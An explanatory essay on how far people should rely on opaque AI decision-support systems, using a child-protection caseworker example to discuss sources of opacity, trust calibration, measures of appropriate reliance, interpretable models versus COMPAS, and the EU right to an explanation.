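# How far to rely on AI decision support whose workings are hidden

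## What it means to rely on a system whose workings are hidden

A decision support system is software that gives a person a score, a ranking, a shortlist or a recommendation to use in making a decision. Hospitals use them to pick out patients who may be getting worse, banks to judge borrowers, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and armies to find possible targets. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that the people who use them, and sometimes the people who built them, cannot say why the system gave one output rather than another.

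Suppose a caseworker in a child-protection office opens a report from a school nurse about a seven-year-old who keeps coming to class hungry. The office's software recommends closing the file without a home visit. The caseworker asks why, but her supervisor does not know. The software's vendor says that the model combines several hundred pieces of data about the family and that no single one accounts for the result. She has eleven other files to get through that afternoon. Following a wrong recommendation would leave a child without help, while ignoring a correct one would put the family through a needless, intrusive visit and make another family wait longer for theirs.

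### What each form of support leaves out

The office could have bought its software in any of four forms, and each would have kept something different from her.

A risk score of 3 out of 20 does not show what went into it. Two families can both score 3, one because nothing is wrong and the other because the agency holds almost no records on it. It can also be unclear what the score predicts, since "risk" could mean the chance of an injury, a later court case, or another phone call to the office.

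A ranking puts the day's files in order of urgency but doesn't show how much more urgent one is than the next. Files four and five might be nearly tied or far apart, and the top file on a quiet day may be less serious than the tenth on a bad one.

A filter determines which reports the caseworker sees at all. Shortlists of job applicants work this way, and so do hospital alarms, which filter out the patients they don't sound for. Filters are the hardest form of decision support to check, because the caseworker would have to look at reports she does not know exist. She finds out that a filter let through a harmless report as soon as she reads it, but she may never find out that it dropped a serious one.

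A recommendation names one action but leaves out the alternatives and the goal behind the choice. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, give the example of a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The recommendation was correct about distance, but it left out the hiker's interest in staying dry and unhurt, as well as the options of waiting for the fog to clear, turning back, or calling a more experienced hiker. Benk and Sokol argue that when a system offers one output and the user can only accept or reject it, the system has in effect made the choice. The caseworker's screen also leaves out options, since besides closing the file or visiting, she could ring the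 nurse.

All four forms depend on output selection, the step that determines what the system shows, in what order, and what it leaves out. In practice the forms also overlap. A recommendation, for example, is often just a score with a cut-off that someone at the company or agency chose.

### Where the opacity comes from

The supervisor and the company gave the caseworker two different kinds of non-answer. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine "thinks"* separates three sources of opacity that people tend to lump together. One is secrecy, where a company or a government knows how the system works and will not tell. Another is lack of expertise, as when the code is public but the caseworker cannot read it. The last is the complexity of models that learn from large amounts of data. Each source needs a different remedy. A court order or a better contract can end secrecy, and training or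 hiring someone can make up for missing expertise, but neither does much about complexity. Even if the company handed over everything it has, the caseworker and the company's own engineers might still not know why the software recommended closing this file.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes opacity in practice, which comes from what a particular user lacks, from opacity in principle, where it may be that no human is able to understand the system. According to the paper, virtually all machine learning systems trained on large datasets have both kinds.

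Philosophers mostly use a definition from Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given moment if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys had computer simulations in mind. Scientists may have written the underlying model themselves and still be unable to follow the computation, because it is too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce.

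Carlos Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) brings out two consequences of this. A system is opaque only relative to somebody, so the caseworker's software may be more opaque to her than to the engineer who maintains it. And the impossibility in the stronger definition is practical rather than logical, since it comes from limited time, money and computing power. Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2019) usefully tightens the definition by reading the relevant elements as the steps that justify the result, and asking whether X can both get access to those steps and survey them. On this reading, a printout of every step does not help if nobody can take it in. Alvarado's *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (2021), however, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limitations of the people using them.

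A neural network shows how a system can be open to inspection and still make no sense to anyone. Each artificial neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function σ:

output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The network is many of these neurons feeding into one another. Training starts with initial weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the average error on a set of examples. This procedure is well understood, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine learning class often have to program it themselves. But it produces a long list of weights that nobody chose individually. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. With three inputs and one neuron, a person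 could read the weights as reasons: missed meals count for a lot, distance from the school for very little. With millions of weights in many layers, a single weight can't be read this way. A language model is a much larger network of the same kind that learns to predict text. Anyone with the weights could in theory redo the whole calculation by hand and get the same recommendation, but they still wouldn't know why it was "close the file".

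A network's workings are hard to understand partly because the features it builds up inside itself need not correspond to any concept that people have a word for. Humphreys calls this representational opacity in later work discussed in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026). The training process is another source of difficulty. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) separate prediction opacity (nobody knows which real-world patterns the trained network encodes) from learning opacity (nobody fully understands how training produced the network). Even designers with full access to the training process face learning opacity. Stein and Raidl trace it partly to the way small changes in the starting weights can grow into significantly different behaviour, much as in other complex systems. Since that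 sensitivity is built into how networks learn, they conclude that some opacity may be irreducible.

Some researchers think the pessimism has gone too far. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the startup Goodfire, argued that networks look inscrutable largely because people have studied them with bad tools. In 2023 Cammarata interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports a figure near 90% on a similar measure for a larger model, from an audit that Cammarata calls preliminary. But to Neel Nanda, who leads this kind of research at Google DeepMind, several of the neurons still seem to have more than one meaning, and a label for each neuron would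 not guarantee a complete picture, because neurons act in combination.

That last objection seems the most important one for the caseworker. A list of what each neuron responds to is still far from a reason for closing a particular file. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), current methods give only partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the abilities people most want to understand. The share of a model that researchers can interpret may well rise quickly, but for now she has to act without a full explanation.

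### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Research on how people treat machines they do not fully understand began with autopilots and factory controllers, well before current AI. Much of the later work starts from a 2004 review by two engineers, Lee and See, called *Trust in automation*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help achieve someone's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, so the caseworker relies on the software when she acts on its output. Trustworthiness is how capable the software is at the job, regardless of how she feels about it.

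These come apart all the time. Lee and See place trust in a chain that they borrow from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention turns into action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often do not. An operator may trust the automation and have no time to switch it on. The caseworker might distrust the software and follow it anyway because her office demands a page of justification every time she departs from it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same point about AI advice and warn that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on a system in the right cases. What an office should want is appropriate reliance: its staff follow the system when it is right and depart from it when it is wrong, as far as the information they have allows. (How to measure that is a problem of its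 own.)

Trust still matters, because it guides reliance when a full understanding is out of reach. Lee and See describe how well trust fits a system in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. *Calibration* is the match between trust and the system's real capability. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes, so a person who would call both a 60% accurate system and a 95% accurate one "pretty good" has poor resolution. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole.

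Trust can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong for particular kinds of case. If the caseworker's software is right on 95% of reports from schools and 60% of anonymous phone calls, and the office receives equal numbers of each, it is right 77.5% of the time overall. If she trusts it to exactly that degree on every file, her trust is right on average, but too low for the school reports and much too high for the phone calls. Her trust lacks functional specificity. It also needs temporal specificity, because the 95% may not hold if schools change how they fill in their forms.

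Benk and Sokol report that trust is usually considered warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so a caseworker who trusts good software because its screens look professional is right only by luck. Lee and See name three kinds of information that can support trust: performance (what the system does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). Opacity removes most of the information about process, which leaves the caseworker with a track record and a statement of intent, both probably secondhand. Lee and See add that trust with only one basis can be volatile, which might explain how one serious error could turn an office against software it had used happily for a year.

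### Relying too much and too little

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley named the ways people go wrong with automation. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the machine or to make biased decisions. *Disuse* is the rejection of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefits the mills could have gained.

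For decision support, *over-reliance* (following wrong outputs) and *under-reliance* (rejecting right ones) are clearer terms than "misuse", which sounds like bad intent. The older terms also fit some forms of support better than others. Parasuraman and Riley describe use as voluntary, with an operator who turns the automation on or off. That description fits a filter less well, because the caseworker never turned it on and cannot depart from an output she never sees.

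Over-reliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to miss what the system did not flag, even when other evidence points the other way. If a nurse's notes describe bruises and the caseworker closes the file because the software recommended it, she has followed a bad suggestion. If she skims past the bruises because the software highlighted nothing, she shows the same bias without having received a suggestion. A heavy workload can help explain such lapses, and Parasuraman and Riley list workload among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation.

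Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. People tend to forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's, even when the machine makes fewer of them. However, some studies find that people prefer the algorithm.

Both are tendencies, and neither guarantees a bad result in a given case. A caseworker who clicks "accept" on everything will do well as long as the software does. Raees and Papangelis would still not call her reliance appropriate, because she is only complying and would also accept the software's mistakes.

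### Four views of what reliance should rest on

People disagree about what should determine how far the caseworker relies on her software. Some think she should not rely on a recommendation in a decision this serious unless she can see the reasons for it. Others think a proven record on cases like hers is enough, even if nobody can explain the individual outputs. A third group thinks a person must make the decision and answer for it, however good the system's record. Still others say this asks too much of one caseworker with eleven more files on her desk, so the institution must test the system, limit its use and monitor it.

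## How appropriate reliance is defined and measured

All four views promise appropriate reliance, so comparing them takes some way to measure how often people achieve it.

Suppose the office pulls 1,000 old files for which it now knows whether a home visit was needed. On each one, the caseworker first decides alone whether to close the file or visit. Then she sees the software's recommendation and makes a final decision. Her first decisions and the recommendations compare like this:

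| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker right | 780 | 70 |
| Caseworker wrong | 120 | 30 |

Of 1,000 files, the software alone gets 900 right and the caseworker alone gets 850. If she always chose the better of the two answers, she would get 970 right. She would still get the other 30 wrong, because she and the software make the same mistake on them.

### Agreement, accuracy and questionnaires

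The office can most quickly count how often its staff end up agreeing with the software, or how often they switch to its answer after first disagreeing. Neither count shows whether they switched on the right files. The caseworker and the software start out agreeing on 810 files and disagreeing on 190. If she switches on 120 of the 190, she agrees with the software on 93% of all files, whichever 120 she picks. If the software was right on all 120, she gets 970 files right. If she switches on all 70 files where it was wrong and on 50 where it was right, she gets 830 right, fewer than the 850 she would have got right without seeing a recommendation.

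Agreement can also mislead when the users are experts. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) examined four studies of medical diagnosis with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed up to 81% of the time, but the AI's effect on decision quality varied a lot between studies.

The share of correct final decisions is more useful, and 16 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report it. But a caseworker who ignores good advice can get the same score as one who accepts bad advice, so the office can't tell from a poor score what to fix.

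Questionnaires measure appropriate reliance less directly, because they ask people how they feel about the system or how much they think they rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425). Their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would not show that people followed the AI in the right cases.

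### Three ways to sort the outcomes

Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in the 22 studies. The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns, and the views label them differently:

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | left out | detrimental reliance |
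| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | left out | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
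| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | left out | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate | left out | beneficial reliance |

Ten studies take the *traditional* view, which defines appropriate reliance using only the advice and the final decision. Under this view, the caseworker relied appropriately on the software for the 780 files that she and the software both got right, even though it didn't change her decisions.

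Ten more take the *appropriateness* view, which comes from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* by Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023). This view counts only the 190 cases in which the advice differs from the person's first decision, because when the two match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system or on their own judgment.

The *dominance* view, which only two studies take, keeps all eight patterns and asks whether the technology's influence on the person helped or harmed. Its labels are confusing because "over-reliance" covers any switch to the system's answer, even one that corrects a mistake. Campagner and colleagues, some of whom proposed this view, compare patterns by their odds, for instance by dividing the odds that a person keeps a wrong answer despite correct advice by the odds that the person abandons that answer. They found that clinicians reading MRI scans had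 a strong tendency to stick to their first answers, which reduced the benefit the AI could have had.

Those clinicians are unusual in this research, since 20 of the 22 studies in the review used novices, mostly crowd workers recruited online. Seven studies simulated the AI instead of building one, and most measured one-off encounters, so they provide little evidence of how reliance develops over months on the job. In about half of the studies, the researchers acknowledge that their participants had little expertise or stake in the task. The rates these studies report may not apply in a child-protection office, though the definitions may.

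### Two ratios and a break-even point

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance in cases where the person and the AI disagree. They use two ratios, relative AI reliance (*a*) and relative self-reliance (*s*).

a = files where she was wrong, the software was right and she switched ÷ all files where she was wrong and the software was right

s = files where she was right, the software was wrong and she held firm ÷ all files where she was right and the software was wrong

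A perfect user would have a = 1 and s = 1. In the office's test, if she leaves alone the files on which she and the software agreed, her total is

correct files = 780 + 120a + 70s

With a = 0.8 and s = 0.2, she gets 780 + 96 + 14 = 890 files right. That is more than the 850 she gets alone, but fewer than the software would get by deciding everything. She switches to the software's answer on 80% of the files where it is right and 80% of the files where it is wrong, so she could do as well by switching on a random 80%. With a = 0.9 and s = 0.5, she gets 780 + 108 + 35 = 923 right, which is more than the software gets alone.

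For the pair to come out ahead, 780 + 120a + 70s must be more than 900. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

70s > 120(1 − a)

The left side is the number of the software's mistakes she catches, and the right side is the number of correct recommendations she rejects. At a = 0.8, she needs an s above about 0.34. If a is below about 0.42, she can't beat the software, because catching all 70 of its mistakes would not make up for the correct recommendations she rejects.

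The condition treats every mistake as equally bad, which is doubtful here because leaving a hungry child without help is worse than making a needless visit. This difference in harm also affects how sure she should be before she closes a file.

Schemmer and colleagues measured their ratios in 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. When the advice came without explanations, a was about 0.30 and s about 0.72. At those rates, the caseworker would get roughly 866 files right, more than she does alone but fewer than the software does.

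Schemmer and colleagues read the low a as a "severe share of under-reliance", which seems harsh. Their AI was 86% accurate in general, but they chose the reviews so that its advice was wrong half the time. Participants without explanations were right 55.5% of the time on their own. Nobody had told the participants how accurate the AI was. Sticking with their first answers was sensible on average, even though it meant rejecting some good advice.

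The experiment also shows a problem with questionnaires. Participants who said they trusted the AI more followed its right advice slightly more often but resisted its wrong advice slightly less often. A higher trust score can therefore go with reliance that is better in one way and worse in another.

A single score can hide this trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, because people accepted more of the right advice. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the two ratios moved in opposite directions. Example-based explanations led to a higher *a* than feature-based explanations,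 and to a lower *s* than no explanation.

Both ratios depend on knowing the person's first decision, which ordinary work rarely records. The caseworker opens a file with the recommendation already on her screen, and making her decide first would change the behaviour the office wants to measure. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that deciding first may reduce over-reliance and may also anchor people to their own answers, which could partly explain why a was so low. They suggest estimating the first decision instead, with a model of how people decide without advice.

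Another question is how high a and s should be. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate when the pair outperforms both the person alone and the system alone, which pairs often fail to do in practice. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that a pair can meet this standard and still perform badly if the person and the system each perform even worse alone. Good overall results can also hide a group of families for whom the pair does worse than the software would alone. And because the test requires knowing the right answers, the office can use it to assess last year's decisions, but a caseworker can't use it to decide whether to follow a current recommendation.

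### What an ideal user could have done

The figure of 970 assumes that the caseworker knows which answer will turn out right, which nobody deciding a live file does. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, give the example that taking an umbrella was a good decision if the forecast made rain likely enough, even if the day stayed dry. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make the same distinction between a decision and its outcome for AI advice. *Outcome-graded* reliance is judged by whether the advice proved correct, and *strategy-graded* reliance by whether following it was the better choice given what was known at the time.

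Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turn the second idea into a measurement in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They imagine an ideal Bayesian user who sees the case, the person's first answer and the system's answer. The user also knows how often each answer is right in cases like this one, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff.

Suppose 110 of the office's 190 disagreements concern reports from schools, and the software is right on 100 of them. The other 80 concern anonymous phone calls, and the caseworker is right on 60 of those. If nothing else in the files separates good recommendations from bad ones, the ideal user follows the software on every school report and the caseworker's judgment on every phone call. She gets 780 + 100 + 60 = 940 cases right. In hindsight, she chose wrongly in 30 disagreements, but nobody with the same information could expect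 to do better.

The user's starting point is the better of two policies, always following the software or always following the caseworker. Here that gives 900, so combining the software and the caseworker can add at most 40 files.

Now take the caseworker with a = 0.8 and s = 0.2, who got 890. She falls 50 short of the ideal user. She also followed the software on 152 disagreements, when the ideal number was 110. Guo and colleagues ask how well an ideal user would do if she had to follow the software exactly as often as the real one did. She would follow it on all 110 school reports and on 42 phone calls, and would average 919 correct files. This splits the shortfall in two. The 21 files between 940 and 919 are *reliance loss*, which comes from following the software too often. The 29 files between 919 and 890 are *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. In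 general,

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

where R is the ideal user's score, Rᵐ is the ideal score at the real person's rate of following, B is the real person's score and R₀ is the score of the better blanket policy. The division expresses each loss as a share of what combining the two could have added.

The caseworker with a = 0.9 and s = 0.5 is 17 files short of the ideal, and almost all of that is reliance loss. She already follows the software on the right kinds of file and only needs to follow it less on phone calls. The same advice would hurt the first caseworker. She switches blindly, so if she switched less often she would lose more right answers than she saved. Guo and colleagues concede that steps to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

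Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments this way. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed it more than was ideal, but find that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would not have addressed the main problem. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained almost nothing by also considering the participants' judgments. In the third, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who gave their own prediction first had a lower reliance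 loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss, which is another reason to be careful with results from tests that require a first decision.

The benchmark needs an estimate of how often each answer is right in similar cases, but when every case is a different piece of text, no two are quite alike. Guo and colleagues' main calculation treats each case as its own kind. This gives the ideal user something close to hindsight, which the benchmark was meant to avoid, and so can exaggerate the discrimination loss. Their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases together.

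Real participants often have far less information than the ideal user. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that reported flaws in how people decide with AI. Only 10 gave participants, in at least one condition, enough information to work out the best decision. The other studies can still show that people did better with one display than with another. But it is hard to conclude that someone over-relied on a system if nobody told them how often it was wrong or how their answers would be scored.

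### When nobody can say what the right answer was

Benk and Sokol object to the whole approach. They argue that calibrating trust presupposes that someone knows the right answer, that the standard for judging it doesn't change and that the decision problem is fixed. These conditions hold in what decision theorists call a small world, where someone could list all the options, the possible states of the world and their consequences. Many real decisions belong to large worlds, where people don't know all of these and may have no way to find out. Leonard Savage, whose work underlies the Bayesian theory that Guo and colleagues use, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory to large worlds. According to Benk and Sokol, many experiments reduce a large-world problem to a small-world one to make it measurable.

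The caseworker's test did this too, because it depended on the office knowing whether each visit had been needed. A closed file that nobody reopened might mean that the child was fine or that the nurse gave up calling. The standard can also shift. After a year of using software that weights missed school meals heavily, the caseworker may start to see them as the main sign of neglect. She would then be judging the software by a standard it had helped to form. The test was also limited to two options, as her screen was.

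Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration needs more than a better formal basis, such as the framework Guo and colleagues supply. They say the framework works well because someone has already defined the decision problem, and only when that has been done. They agree with Hullman and colleagues that experiments often leave the problem underspecified, but not that studies without a defined problem should therefore count as descriptive, because they think this rules out the settings that matter most.

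Hullman and colleagues fairly argue, though, that calling a decision bad requires some standard, and that anyone who rejects theirs should defend another with equal rigour. They don't claim that people are perfectly rational. Benk and Sokol would judge a decision by how well its structure reflects the person's goals and whether they chose a suitable strategy. They admit that this is difficult, and that few people would call the injured hiker's choice a success however sound the process was.

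The objection seems weak when the software predicts whether another report will arrive within six months, because the office can wait six months and then calculate a and s. It seems decisive when the caseworker has to judge what the family needs, a much larger question that a good score on the prediction doesn't answer. Raees and Papangelis see a similar gap for generative AI, whose outputs often can't be checked against a single right answer, while nearly all existing measures assume a recommendation that a person can accept or reject.

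## The view that users must be able to see the reasons

In the office's test, the software was right on 100 of the 110 school reports where it and the caseworker disagreed, so an ideal user would follow it on all 110. People who think the caseworker must be able to see the software's reasons object that she is deciding about a single report, on a hungry seven-year-old, and nothing on her screen shows whether it is like the ten the software got wrong.

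Suppose she knows from a phone call that the grandmother who cooked for the child moved out last week. If the software already took the move into account, perhaps through a housing record, she would count it twice by adding it herself. If it didn't, she should give the news a lot of weight. Without the reasons, she can't tell whether the software included the move. The family has a similar problem. Their file might contain a missed medical appointment that belongs to another family with the same surname, and even if the mother spots the mistake, nobody can tell her whether it affected the recommendation.

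Many US courts use COMPAS, a commercial score, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reports that COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account. Judges have to combine the crime and the score themselves, and Rudin thinks many may not know this.

### Models that people can read

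Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for high-stakes decisions developers should build models that people can understand, instead of building black boxes and attaching explanations to them. A post-hoc explanation usually comes from a second model that approximates the first. It can't match the original everywhere, because then people could use it in place of the original. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

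Even an explanation that matches every output can give the wrong reasons. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanatory model could reproduce its predictions using race. A defendant would then hear that the prediction was due to race, which the original model never used.

What makes a model interpretable depends on the field, but it often means having few enough parts for a person to hold in mind at once. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin co-wrote, presents an algorithm called CORELS that produces short lists of rules. From records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, it learned this list for predicting a new criminal charge within two years:

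1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The third rule predicts "yes" for a 30-year-old man with five prior offences. If he can show that someone else committed two of them, the prediction changes to "no", and his lawyer can work this out by hand.

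The list looks like something a clerk might have made up, but CORELS found it by searching for the lowest value of

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ was 0.005, so an extra rule was worth including only if it reduced the error by at least half a percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, so CORELS rules out whole families of lists that cannot beat the best one found so far. Rudin reports that it finished the Florida problem in under a minute.

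A points score works similarly but gives a probability. In one that Rudin describes, a 22-year-old leaving prison with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for age and one for the arrests. Two points mean a 73.1% risk of arrest within three years. A 30-year-old with the same record gets one point and a 50% risk, and a 40-year-old gets none and a 26.9% risk. A judge can see how much each fact counts, which helps in deciding how much to add for something the score leaves out.

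### The comparison with COMPAS

The Florida data covered 6,907 people, 46% of whom faced a new charge within two years. The CORELS lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference much smaller than the variation between test samples. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a simple formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. The two inputs were age and the number of prior convictions, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). A replication, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, found that COMPAS was right 65% of the time and the researchers' own standard statistical model 68%.

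The company that sells COMPAS, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. It wrote that most of the 137 items concern a defendant's needs and don't enter the risk score, and that Dressel and Farid had no independent sample to validate their result. The first point makes the contrast between 2 and 137 misleading, but it doesn't make COMPAS any more accurate.

It does weaken another of Rudin's arguments. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of answers, a form with 130 answers will usually contain an error (about 73% of the time, if the errors are independent). But only errors in answers used to calculate the score can change it. With ten such answers, the chance of such an error would be below 10%. Courts have also miscalculated the Public Safety Assessment in serious criminal cases, even though it has only nine factors, all of them published.

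The comparison shows that a secret score gave courts no more accuracy than a list anyone can read. It shows much less about complex models, because COMPAS may not be one. Rudin says experts designed it by hand and that, judging by its documentation, it would be interpretable if the company published it. So its opacity comes from secrecy. None of these methods predicts reoffending well. Predicting "no new charge" for everybody in the Florida data would have been right 54% of the time.

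The readable list is not clearly fairer than COMPAS, since both wrongly predicted a new charge more often for black defendants than for white ones. But anyone reading the list can see a likely cause, because it relies on age and past offences, and the black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. People can then argue about whether a court should use those facts.

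### Whether simple models are less accurate

Rudin argues that many researchers are wrong to assume that a more accurate model has to be harder to understand, at least when the data have meaningful features. When data are limited, a large set of models usually comes close to the best accuracy, even though the models disagree about individual people. Rudin calls this the Rashomon set. If it is large and varied enough, it probably contains a simple model, though Rudin grants that finding one may be hard.

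The argument seems strongest where outcomes are hard to predict, because more models are then nearly tied. But near ties also mean that a small change in the training sample can produce a different list. The researchers trained CORELS on ten overlapping samples of the Florida data. Seven produced the list above or one much like it. The other three produced a list with an extra rule, which predicts a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. The two lists therefore give opposite predictions for a 24-year-old with two prior offences. He could fully understand the list used for him without learning that a slightly different sample would have reversed the prediction.

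The evidence for Rudin's claim is strongest for tabular data, which fits in a spreadsheet. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well as the black boxes, and one that Rudin helped build won a prize. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models to find mistakes in the data, then fixing them, improved performance more than changing the algorithm did.

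More recent work partly supports this view. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models, which fit a separate curve to each feature and add up the results, remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly on small datasets. Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, generally beat deep networks on tabular data. But the simplest models can lose some accuracy. In *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network designed to be interpretable beat standard interpretable models on nearly every dataset and did as well as or slightly worse than XGBoost, a boosted-tree method.

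Even a model that is considered interpretable may be unreadable in practice. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that additive models that include pairs of features often learn shapes too jagged for practitioners to interpret meaningfully. On six tabular benchmarks, Koike's models with simpler shapes were about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with feature pairs. Simplicity can also add training time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that models built to be as sparse as possible took significantly longer to train.

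The loss in accuracy varies from task to task, so an office would have to measure it. Rudin suggests a law requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same job. A stricter version would ban the black box whenever an interpretable model did equally well. The milder rule seems easier to defend, because a buyer could at least see how much accuracy the black box added.

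Images are a harder case because a pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures. It might identify a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. These networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from. Still, a user shown two matching patches may not know whether the network matched them on colour, shape or something irrelevant, such as the lighting.

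Rudin's paper offers no comparable solution for language, and the nurse's report is written in ordinary sentences. A rule list can't use the report until someone turns it into columns such as "missed meals: yes". If a language model does that, the caseworker can read the rules but can't see how the model arrived at the facts they use.

### A right to an explanation

There is also a moral argument for giving reasons to the people a decision affects. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases it on people's need for what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests to those who decide about them and to adjust their behaviour to the rules. This matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't easily opt out of, such as child protection, where a mother can't choose a different office. Vredenburgh argues that opacity threatens this interest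 seriously enough to justify a right to explanation, and that the burden of protecting it is tolerable.

European law already contains a version of this right. The Court of Justice of the European Union made an important ruling on it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which arose from a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. A mobile operator turned down a customer, CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged her not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the agency gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. According to the Vienna court handling the case, this information suggested that her credit was very good.

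The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position can require an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must let them understand which of their data the system used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse a company from explaining it. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule that trade secrets override the right of access was therefore incompatible with EU law.

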